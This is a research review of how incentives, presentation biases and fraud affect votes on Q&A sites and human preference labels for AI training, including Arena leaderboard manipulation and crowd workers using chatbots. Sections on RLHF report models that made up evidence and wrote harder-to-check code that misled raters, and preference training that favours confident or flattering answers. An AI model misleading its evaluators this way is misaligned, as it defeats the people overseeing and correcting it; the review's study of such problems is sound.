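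Higher prices brought significantly longer answers but not better ones. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Edelman of more than 40,000 questions and answers from the site, which found that askers rated longer answers higher. If askers judge effort partly by length, Researchers may have had good reason to write more, since a longer answer would protect their rating and make a refund less likely even when the extra text added nothing useful.

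Researchers with better reputations gave significantly better answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that reputation systems are important for such markets, but their experiment varied prices, not reputations. People who write good answers earn good ratings, so a rating can predict quality and help a client decide whom to hire even if it doesn't motivate anyone to write better answers.

Chen and colleagues note that a field experiment by Harper, Raban and others, also published in 2008, reached the opposite conclusion about price. The team asked 126 questions across several free and paid sites and had a panel judge the answers. Google Answers gave the best answers when the team paid $10 or more, but at $3 it did no better than Yahoo Answers, which was free.

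The two results may be compatible. A Researcher who receives $2.25 for a $3 question has little reason to spend half an hour on it, while one who receives $15 for a $20 question may already do as much work as the question requires. Raising the price from $20 to $30 would then improve the answer little. The questions also differed, since Harper's team wrote its own. In both experiments, Researchers chose which questions to answer, so a higher price could attract a different Researcher instead of getting more effort from the same one.

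*The incentive structure in an online information market*, another study of Google Answers, concludes that money attracted people and social rewards kept them active. It found that tips mattered most to both frequent and occasional Researchers, followed by comments and ratings for the frequent ones and price for the occasional ones. But the study compared people who had already chosen how much to work, so those who enjoy comments and ratings may simply be more likely to stay.

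Quora also ran a programme that paid people for questions, based on the visitors and advertising income each question brought in. This gave them a reason to ask what many people would search for, whether or not they wanted to know the answer. The programme is therefore weak evidence of how payment affects the quality of answers, and even weaker evidence for ratings.

### When the reward is for rating

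The badge studies mostly counted votes and edits without checking whether they were right, so they can't show on their own that points or badges corrupt judgements. The closest evidence comes from Anderson and colleagues, who noticed that people voted more positively before earning the Electorate badge than after. People may have approved posts hurriedly to reach the badge, but they may also have become more critical with experience. Yanovsky and colleagues' false targets could help distinguish these causes. If votes also became less positive after the 500th, where there is no badge, experience would be the more likely cause.

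Easy approval would affect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more than preference labels. A user can give every answer a thumbs up, but a rater who must choose between two answers can't approve both, so generosity alone doesn't change the label. Suppose a company starts rewarding users for feedback in the same week that it releases a new model, and approval rises from 60% to 65%. The new model may be better, or users may be clicking thumbs up to collect the reward.

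The Google Answers experiment suggests that once raters are paid adequately, paying more per comparison won't necessarily make their judgements more careful. If raters also have to explain their choices, higher pay might lead to longer explanations. However, researching an answer is different work from comparing two finished ones, and the experiment did not test a bonus for accuracy.

OpenAssistant, in which volunteers wrote and rated chatbot conversations as training data, resembles rating on a community site more closely because it gave its volunteers points. Measuring the effect of the points would require comparing similar people who were and were not offered them. Comparing high scorers with low scorers would not isolate that effect, since the keenest volunteers would probably have done the most work anyway.

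Such a trial also has to be large. Suppose careful raters get 80% of check questions right and a points system lowers this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group would need to answer about 2,900 check questions. At ten checks per rater, that is about 290 raters with points and 290 without, and more if some raters are much better than others. A trial with 30 raters in each group could easily miss a drop of this size, although it might clearly show that points made people rate more.

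## Experiments on how people choose between answers

Rewards affect how much people vote or rate, but how answers are presented also affects which one they choose. Even with no points at stake, someone may pick an answer because it is at the top of the page, is longer than the others or sounds more confident. Paid raters see fewer of these cues than site voters because they usually compare two answers and can't see what anyone else chose.

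### Paid workers judging a site's answers

In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge answers from the Stack Exchange site for people learning English. Each worker saw ten questions and chose the most correct answer to each. The page listed either the two oldest or the eight oldest answers. Workers earned $0.50 for the task, which typically took eight to ten minutes, so typical pay was less than $4 an hour.

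One group of 270 workers saw the answers in random order without scores. Another group of 228 saw the answers sorted by scores shown beside them. The researchers had generated these scores at random, but the instructions described each one as the number of people who had chosen that answer before. In both groups, an answer's position was unrelated to its quality, so any general preference for one position over another was position bias.

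When a page showed eight answers, workers favoured those near the top whether or not they saw scores. Those who saw scores made 68% of their choices from the top four, compared with the 50% expected without bias. When a page showed two answers, workers who saw scores chose the first 58% of the time, but those who did not see scores favoured the second. This preference for the second answer is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001), and the researchers had no explanation for it.

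A paid rater comparing two chatbot answers is in much the same position as those workers. If a company assumed its raters favour the first answer and adjusted their labels accordingly, it could make the bias worse. It would be safer to shuffle the order and count how often raters pick the first answer.

Visible scores mainly strengthened the preference for the top of the list. Workers moved the mouse over later answers 5% less often when they could see scores. But among answers in the same position, they were no more likely to choose one with a higher score. The experiment couldn't fully separate the effects of score and position, because the highest-scoring answer was always at the top. Burghardt and colleagues say that early results from a version in which scores were unrelated to position also showed little effect of scores alone.

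The researchers compared these choices with real votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. When two answers were visible, the first received almost the same share of votes as in the experiment, even though these sites rank answers by votes, which should partly reflect quality. The researchers conclude that position usually matters more than quality, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because site voters and paid workers could arrive at the same percentage for different reasons. With eight answers, site voters favoured the top answer more strongly than the workers did, as they would if it were better.

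### Votes for tied answers

A change on Stack Exchange provides a test with real voters. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. It then began shuffling them, so the older of two tied answers appeared first only half the time. Burghardt and colleagues used Stack Overflow's votes to measure how much this reduced the older answer's advantage.

The older answer was up to 30% more likely to receive a vote when it always came first than when the site shuffled the pair. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page. On pages with 15 answers, the older one received about 45% of the tied pair's votes when it always came first and about 35% when the order was shuffled. If 35% is the average of its shares in first and second place, its share in second place was about 25%, and moving it to first would have nearly doubled that share.

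The comparison assumes that voters' habits did not change for some other reason at the same time. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used only data from the six months on either side of the change. An earlier study by Oktay, Taylor and Jensen found no significant effect, apparently because it combined questions that had few answers with questions that had many.

### Longer answers and longer lists

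In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) had already found that the number of answers matters across the whole network. They used logistic regression on 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities to estimate how each feature of an answer relates to its chance of being chosen when the other features are held constant. The features included the answer's place on the page, its readability, its writer's reputation and its share of the total words in all answers to the question.

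An answer's position on the page and its share of the words predicted people's choices best, and both became more important as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20. Reputation and readability made little difference.

An answer's share of words depends on how long the competing answer is. An answer of 200 words has a 67% share beside one of 100 words but only a 33% share beside one of 400. Once the analysis accounted for share, word count had a slightly negative effect. Voters apparently favoured answers that were longer than their rivals, rather than long answers in general.

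The longest answer on a page may also be the most complete, and the researchers had no independent grades to rule this out. They suspect that people faced with many answers stop reading every one and rely on what stands out. The people who vote on long lists may also be less careful to begin with.

Askers relied even more than voters did on an answer's position on the page and its share of the words, so acceptance is a doubtful measure of quality. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it, although acceptance doesn't change the answer. Askell and colleagues built training pairs from Stack Exchange using a score that adds a point for acceptance to the vote total. Acceptance may already have raised that total, so the asker's opinion can count twice.

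### Following other people's votes

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether one visible vote leads to more. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit to start with a false upvote, a false downvote, or no false vote, for comparison.

The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment with a false upvote than an untreated one, and comments with false upvotes ended with ratings 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other readers seemed to correct them with upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor explains in the 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias that the false votes drew more people to rate a comment but also changed the proportion of upvotes given by similar groups of users. Some people had therefore changed their opinion, or at least the opinion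 they expressed.

According to MIT News, false upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about IT or economics. The subject may also explain why scores had so little effect of their own in the experiment with English questions, since people may rely less on others' opinions when they can judge an answer for themselves. The tasks differed too. The news readers voted on single comments, while the paid workers chose the best of several answers.

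Unlike voters on sites with visible scores, raters who can't see each other's choices can't copy each other's mistakes. A company could reintroduce the problem by showing raters an AI judge's verdict before they decide. Working alone also doesn't protect raters from biases they share. For example, they may all prefer the more confident answer.

### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of chatbot answers to see whether raters would still notice errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions, such as to respond cautiously, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd workers then marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The figures below exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

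| Instruction to the model | Answers in which workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers caught at most about 57% of the errors in the cautious answers and 9% of those in the authoritative ones, even if every error they reported was real. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction and knew what they were testing. Still, the researchers found more errors in the authoritative answers than in the cautious ones, while the workers reported fewer.

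Inattention doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the same model had written to a different question. Workers rated it below the proper answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them would have passed a check question of this kind. They also marked the mismatched answers as less factual, although the facts in them were no worse. Their poor overall impression had evidently affected their judgement of accuracy. Even if a company asks raters to score accuracy separately, the score may therefore partly reflect tone.

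Raters' overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68) and with length, until the answers became repetitive. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. If raters prefer an answer with a mistake to no answer, training on their scores may discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know.

Programmers sometimes accept wrong answers even when they can test them by running the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed 12 programmers pairs of answers to Stack Overflow questions, one written by a person and the other by ChatGPT. The programmers could run code and search the documentation, and got through about five questions each in 20 minutes. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had made them believe its answers were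 right.

The programmers still preferred the human answer about 65% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were incorrect. That figure is high partly because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight randomly chosen questions wrongly. The study had 12 participants, too few to estimate precisely how often programmers in general miss errors.

*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) gives a more favourable view of the same generation of ChatGPT. The researchers themselves compared ChatGPT's answers to 130 Stack Overflow questions with answers from the site. They preferred ChatGPT's for 97 questions and found no answer from either source fundamentally wrong. Kabir and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which a single mistaken term or claim made an answer incorrect, and found errors in 52% of 517 ChatGPT answers. Current models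 make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but raters may not have become better at noticing the ones that remain, particularly if these are harder to spot.

Agreement with the user can also make a wrong answer more attractive. Sharma and others (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that training on human preferences can make a model's answers more agreeable but less truthful. A rater judging someone else's conversation has no opinion of their own at stake, but may still see agreement as a sign of helpfulness. Chatbot users judge replies to their own opinions, so flattery is probably a greater risk in user feedback.

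### How training enlarges a small bias

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one confident and one cautious, and pick the confident answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model that best fits these labels scores the confident answer ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, above the cautious one.

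Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model by an amount that depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Full training multiplies the odds of a confident answer over a cautious one by e^(gap/β). The table assumes a starting model that writes each kind of answer half the time.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds of a confident answer multiplied by | Share of confident answers after training |
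|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

With β at 1, the model happens to match the raters' split. Developers commonly use values of 0.1 or less, because training would barely improve the model otherwise. At 0.05, the model almost never sounds cautious, even when the raters' preference against cautious answers is so weak that it would be hard to detect in 200 labels.

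Training also amplifies the preferences that developers want. If raters recognised the correct answer 80% of the time, it would score 1.4 points higher, far more than the 0.2 points for confidence. The danger arises when raters seldom notice errors. If correctness adds only 0.15 points, a confident wrong answer scores 0.2, a cautious right one 0.15 and a confident right one 0.35. A model that can find the right answer still does best by giving it confidently, but one that can't scores higher by sounding confident than by being cautious.

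Collecting more labels on the trained model's answers may not reveal the problem. If 98% of those answers are confident, few new pairs will include a cautious one, so the labels will provide little information about raters' preference for confidence.

The reward model can also extend a preference beyond the range of answers that raters saw. Suppose most of the rated answers were 100 to 400 words long and raters preferred the longer ones. The reward model may then give an even higher score to a 1,000-word answer, even if raters would have found it repetitive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from a 2023 study by Singhal and others, in which training against a reward model built from Stack Exchange upvotes led a language model to write longer answers of lower quality.

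### Training that made errors harder to notice

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model makes people approve more of its wrong answers. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its choices, and another wrote short programs. The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments, and another version with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed two simple tests.

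They then recruited 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python. These raters judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table shows how often the raters approved wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
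| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had a financial reason to be careful. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on answers from before the training. The trained reading models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed the tests that raters wrote themselves.

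However, ordinary training may not have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages very short. In about 86% to 88% of the reading examples, the language model received too little text to determine the answer, and the reward model received none of the passage. In terms of the earlier example, correctness was worth almost nothing, so training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive.

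Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer language model and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, so the full passages account for much of the gain. In their copy of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose. This no longer happened even with the cut passages, so the newer model or the new prompt must also have made a difference.

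According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, because human judges can't check everything. This is reasonable for the reward model, since a rater with three minutes can't read a long passage closely, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the text from the model that has to answer.

The critics did not repeat the experiment with people, so its finding that raters approved more wrong answers still holds for the models it tested. But it is weak evidence about how often training misleads raters when a model has the information it needs. Together, the two studies suggest that training is most likely to mislead raters when neither they nor the model can check the answer. Many voters on a question-answering site are in a similar position when they upvote a solution without trying it.

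### Correcting for order, length and tone

Even when developers shuffle the answers, position bias still affects individual choices. Suppose raters pick the first answer without reading on 20% of pairs and pick the better answer 80% of the time on the rest. They choose the better answer in 84% of pairs if it always comes first, 64% if it always comes second, and 74% if the order is shuffled. With shuffling, the reward model would estimate a gap of 1.05 points between the two answers, instead of the 1.39 it would estimate if raters always read both answers carefully.

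In an experiment with paid workers, Burghardt and colleagues found that the workers' choices were fairly consistent when averaged over answer positions. They compared how often workers chose each answer from lists of two and from lists of eight. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them. The researchers suggest that a site could shuffle new answers and hide their scores at first, then use those early votes to rank them. Position bias would then draw readers to the better answers.

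Developers can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + c × d))

Here d is how many hundred words longer A is than B, and c is the estimated effect of each extra hundred words on raters. The developers estimate c together with the scores, then train the language model on r alone. Suppose raters pick A 70% of the time, A is 200 words longer, and c is 0.2. The total gap is 0.85 points, of which length accounts for 0.4. That leaves 0.45 points, so we would expect raters to pick A about 61% of the time if the answers were equally long.

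AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model judges chatbots' answers, introduced a similar correction in 2024. The correlation between its ranking of chatbots and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That is evidence for correcting AI judges when ranking chatbots, but not for correcting human labels before training. The correction can also remove too much. If longer answers are often better because they contain a necessary step, part of c reflects quality, and removing it would teach the model to leave the step out.

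A confident tone is harder to correct than length because developers can't measure it as easily. Hosking and colleagues found that workers' overall scores were more closely related to specific errors when the workers looked for those errors first. A checklist may therefore help, provided raters can find the errors.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect faulty programs automatically, using a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The method had been almost perfect at detecting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on those from the model they had trained themselves.

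Companies can measure how tone affects their own raters by writing a cautious and a confident version of the same answer, with the same factual error in both. They would show each rater only one version and compare how often raters notice the error in each. Unlike Hosking and colleagues' experiment, this one would change the tone without changing the errors.

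## Audits of vote fraud and careless rating

Position, length and tone can sway people who are honestly trying to choose the better answer. Others make no such effort and upvote a friend's post without reading it, or paste in a chatbot's work and collect the pay. Site operators, clients and researchers search votes, answers and account records for signs of this cheating.

### Reputation fraud on Stack Overflow

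*Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of cheating on a question-answering site. The researchers searched two "meta" sites, where members discuss the rules, for the words "voting ring". They found 8,551 posts and read a random sample of 1,697. Only 74 described a way of cheating, and the researchers sorted these into six kinds.

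| Kind of fraud | What members do |
|---|---|
| Voting ring | Upvote each other's posts as a group |
| Bounty gaming | Give a bounty to a friend, or offer one to attract votes |
| Revenge voting | Downvote someone's posts because of a grudge |
| Badge hunting | Coordinate votes so that someone earns a badge |
| Edit gaming | Make trivial edits for the points |
| Closing ring | Flag someone's posts for closure as a group |

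Voting rings came up most often, and the researchers conclude that they are the most prevalent kind of vote fraud. But "voting ring" was the search term, which almost guaranteed that result. The posts also cover only what members noticed and complained about.

Some of the cases also affected content quality and access to moderation privileges. In 2016 a moderator deleted the account of someone in a ring that was "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". Staff cancelled the votes of the other ring members but let members with more useful contributions stay. In another case, a member with high reputation used bounties to give someone else enough reputation for moderation privileges.

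### Two ways to flag an account

Stack Overflow doesn't publish who voted for whom, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for indirect signs of vote fraud. Their first method starts with 21,072 members who had exchanged answers with at least one other member. Software sorted them into groups that dealt mostly with each other. The researchers flagged groups that were cut off from the rest of the site and whose members also answered each other quickly, accepted all of each other's answers or posted near-identical text. The most successful version required at least eight answers within the group, all posted within 24 hours of the question. It flagged 111 members in 37 groups.

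The second method flags members whose reputation rose suddenly. Active members gained about 15 points on average between one quarterly copy of the database and the next. The researchers tried three cut-offs, and the middle one, about 65 times the average gain, flagged 7,380 members.

To check both methods, the researchers used members' profile pages, which list any reputation that Stack Overflow has taken back. Among the 111 members in the suspicious groups, 73% had lost reputation this way. For the second method, the share was between 61% and 87%, depending on the cut-off. They summarise these results as "around 60-80%" of suspicious users.

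### Why that figure is not a rate of fraud

The percentage describes only the accounts the methods flagged. About 81 of the 111 members in the suspicious groups had lost reputation, and those 81 are 0.4% of the 21,072 members in the first search. The 0.4% isn't a fraud rate, because the method misses rings whose members also interact with the rest of the site. Stack Overflow also deletes the accounts and posts of members it bans, so the worst offenders may be missing from the data.

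Losing reputation is also weak evidence of fraud. A user loses the points from a vote if the voter's account is deleted, which can happen at the voter's own request. Stack Overflow also cancels votes when an admirer upvotes many of one person's posts in a short time, even if that person knew nothing about it.

Members who receive many votes are more exposed to such losses. Suppose one vote in 1,000 is later cancelled for an innocent reason. A member with 100 votes then has about a 10% chance of losing at least one, and a member with 2,000 votes has an 86% chance. This could explain much of the second method's apparent success, since that method selects the people who gain the most. The members it flagged who had lost reputation had lost an average of only 147 points out of 19,190. Those the first method caught had lost 260 out of 5,501, a much larger share, so the evidence against them is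 somewhat stronger.

### AI-written work from crowd workers

Paid workers can cheat by having a chatbot do the task. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published the first widely cited estimate of how often this happens, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract and received 46 usable summaries. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT. The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written at the usual threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one. It labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests few false alarms, though five is a very small test.

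In a follow-up a month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) used the same task on the recruitment site Prolific. They estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate fell from 28% to 16% when they asked workers not to use AI and showed them the text as an image, which is harder to copy.

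The most recent direct measurements are from July and August 2025, when Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms. They flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI.

| Date | Platform | Task | Estimated share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summary | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summary | 33–35% |
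| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Survey | 84% |

The lower figure for Prolific in 2025 may reflect an easier task rather than workers becoming more honest. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious and easy to hand to a chatbot, while giving an opinion about drones takes little effort. The 8% is also only four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. But the gap between the platforms is too large to be chance. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of the workers also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. Every worker on both platforms had an approval rating above 98%, so a high rating did not guarantee honest work.

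Trying to prevent AI use didn't guarantee better work. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of workers of using AI. In addition, 29% of responses were now poor in a way that predates AI tools, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

### What the tests miss

The share of answers that a test flags depends on the test as well as on the workers:

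flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of answers written by AI, s is the share of AI answers that the test catches, and f is the share of human answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose a test catches 60% of AI answers, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 20% of all answers. Then p is about 27%. If better chatbots later halve the catch rate to 30%, the test will flag only 12% of answers, and cheating will seem to have fallen by 40% even though it hasn't changed.

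Researchers can measure the false-positive rate, f, by running a test on answers from before chatbots were common. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) did this with a test that compares answers with AI-written ones. At a strict setting, the test flagged less than 0.5% of answers from before 2022. A different method in the same paper, in which AI models judge each answer, classed about 31% of later answers as AI-written.

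The catch rate s is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the real cheats. Researchers usually generate the AI answers themselves to test detectors, and workers who want to avoid detection may produce something different. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against AI agents that imitated a whole respondent. Signs in the agents' behaviour were more useful, although targeted instructions could hide any one of them.

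Other checks still work against agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a check based on a video, compared with 17% of AI agents. But a person can watch the video and then copy the remaining answers from a chatbot.

Asking people whether they used AI is also unreliable. In the 2023 prevention experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with near-certain signs of AI use admitted it, while another 31 admitted it without showing those signs. Using two different kinds of test can give a rough idea of how much each misses. Suppose one test finds 40 cheats, another finds 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The second test caught 12 of the first test's 40, or 30%. If it catches the same share of all cheats, there are about 100 in total. The true total is higher if some people know how to avoid both tests.

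### Ratings leave less evidence

All these estimates concern surveys or written answers. A preference label may be a single click, with no text to run through a detector. A rater could ask a chatbot which answer is better and click that one.

Check questions may not expose raters who use AI, because they test whether a rater gives the right answer, not how the rater reached it. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users did worse on a comprehension question than other people (67% correct against 91%), even though every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. These workers had probably used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest, so someone who used a chatbot for everything would pass. The method Liu, Cai and colleagues proposed for choosing check questions could make this worse, because it selects pairs on which a reward model is already confident, and a chatbot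 will probably judge those pairs correctly too.

Some projects ask raters to explain their choices, which gives auditors more evidence to check. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters compared two actions by an AI agent and wrote down their reasons. An AI judge flagged vague explanations. Researchers then reviewed the raters it flagged most often and deleted every label from those whose work they confirmed was poor. This should catch raters who write almost nothing. It may be less effective against raters who use chatbots, because the suspected AI answers in Xu and Malkin's survey were more detailed and polished than the others.

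### Spam and traded accounts at a large contractor

According to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and described by Futurism, spam overwhelmed a project that Scale AI, a large supplier of AI training data, ran for Google. The project was supposed to employ experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot, and many of them were still paid.

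AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement included a screenshot of a dashboard associated with Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. If a client tests people only when they join, a traded account lets someone work under another person's test results. Removing a cheat also achieves little if that person can buy a new account.

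Neither report gives the share of work that was fraudulent. They establish that spam reached a major client's project and that accounts were for sale, but not whether the problem was concentrated in a few projects or common across the industry.

### Private testing on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses public votes to rank AI models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the votes into scores. Arena began as a university project in 2023. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to seek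 one by any means the rules allow.

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns selective publication, not false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

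Choosing the highest score rewards luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right, but noise also inflates the highest score. The published margins imply a random error with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. The best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead predicts only a 53% win rate, but it can raise a model several places where scores are close.

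Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new votes arrive. The two sides' figures differ partly because random error shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but they report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary.

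Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This is a sensible way to correct for luck, because the new votes played no part in choosing the winner. It doesn't stop developers from choosing whatever Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. If the gap was real, the developer could publish the version that voters preferred. Arena considers this a proper use of the leaderboard. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued that letting companies hide their other scores encourages them to game the system.

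Whether the practice is harmful depends on how good the votes are, and there is little evidence about that. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human ratings, so it has an interest in finding public votes poor. The figure is also hard to interpret, because someone choosing at random between two answers would disagree with any expert only about half the time.

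### How few dishonest votes would move a ranking

Researchers have also simulated vote fraud by adding false votes to copies of Arena's records. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding hundreds of votes to a record of about 1.7 million was enough to raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that moving a high-ranked model by one place would take fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving up four places took 3,127 votes for the model in fifth place but only 381 for the lowest-ranked model considered.

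The difference is mostly due to how many votes a model already has. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 comparisons. Another 100 wins would raise its win rate to 51.6% and its score by about 11 points, if its opponents' scores stayed the same. A model that had won half of 30,000 comparisons would gain only about one point from the same 100 wins. New models have few votes and attract the most attention, so their early ranks are the easiest to distort.

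Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found similar results using a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Raising a model two or three places generally required less than 2% of the votes. With up to 10% of the votes, 23 of the models could rise more than ten places. Models near the very top were harder to move.

These simulations show what a dishonest developer could do, not that any developer has done it. A real attempt would leave traces. If Arena paired 129 models at random, each would appear in about 1.6% of comparisons, so a person would need some 65,000 comparisons to vote on one model 1,000 times. Operators can watch for that much activity from related accounts. But some of the simulated strategies were more efficient, so this monitoring offers only partial protection.

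### Cancelling votes and removing raters

Stack Overflow members can't see who cast a vote, but they can see two accounts answering each other within minutes or a newcomer's reputation jumping overnight. They report what they see, and staff can then examine the votes. Software also checks daily for members who have voted on many of another member's posts in a short time, and cancels those votes. Cancelling a vote removes its effect on reputation.

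Outsiders seldom see preference labels, so the client depends on its own checks. It can delete a cheat's labels only if it recorded who made them. If the client has already trained a reward model on those labels, deleting them does not affect the model until the client retrains it.

Removing people also risks punishing the innocent. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, and 39% of the 44 had blocked workers. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey were no faster than everyone else. They took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

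The share of flagged workers who are innocent depends on how common cheating is. The earlier test catches 60% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 8% of workers use AI, as Xu and Malkin estimated for Prolific, about half of the people it flags will be innocent. If 84% do, as on Mechanical Turk, fewer than 2% will be. A client that removes everyone the test flags would therefore treat many honest workers on Prolific unfairly.

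## Surveys, interviews and disputes: volunteer moderators and paid raters

Software can cancel suspicious votes, but people have to handle the cases it misses. On question-answering sites, volunteer moderators do much of that work. They also remove bad answers and deal with complaints from the people who wrote them. Like paid raters, they judge other people's material under rules that a company can change. Surveys, interviews and public disputes show what each group finds hard about the work.

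### What moderators do

The most detailed record of moderators' work comes from Reddit, where volunteers run each community and the site keeps a private log of their actions. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, collected logs from 126 communities, covering more than three million actions by 967 moderator accounts. Thirty-nine of the accounts were bots, which carried out 73% of the actions. The table shows the human moderators' most frequent actions on an average day, totalled across all the communities.

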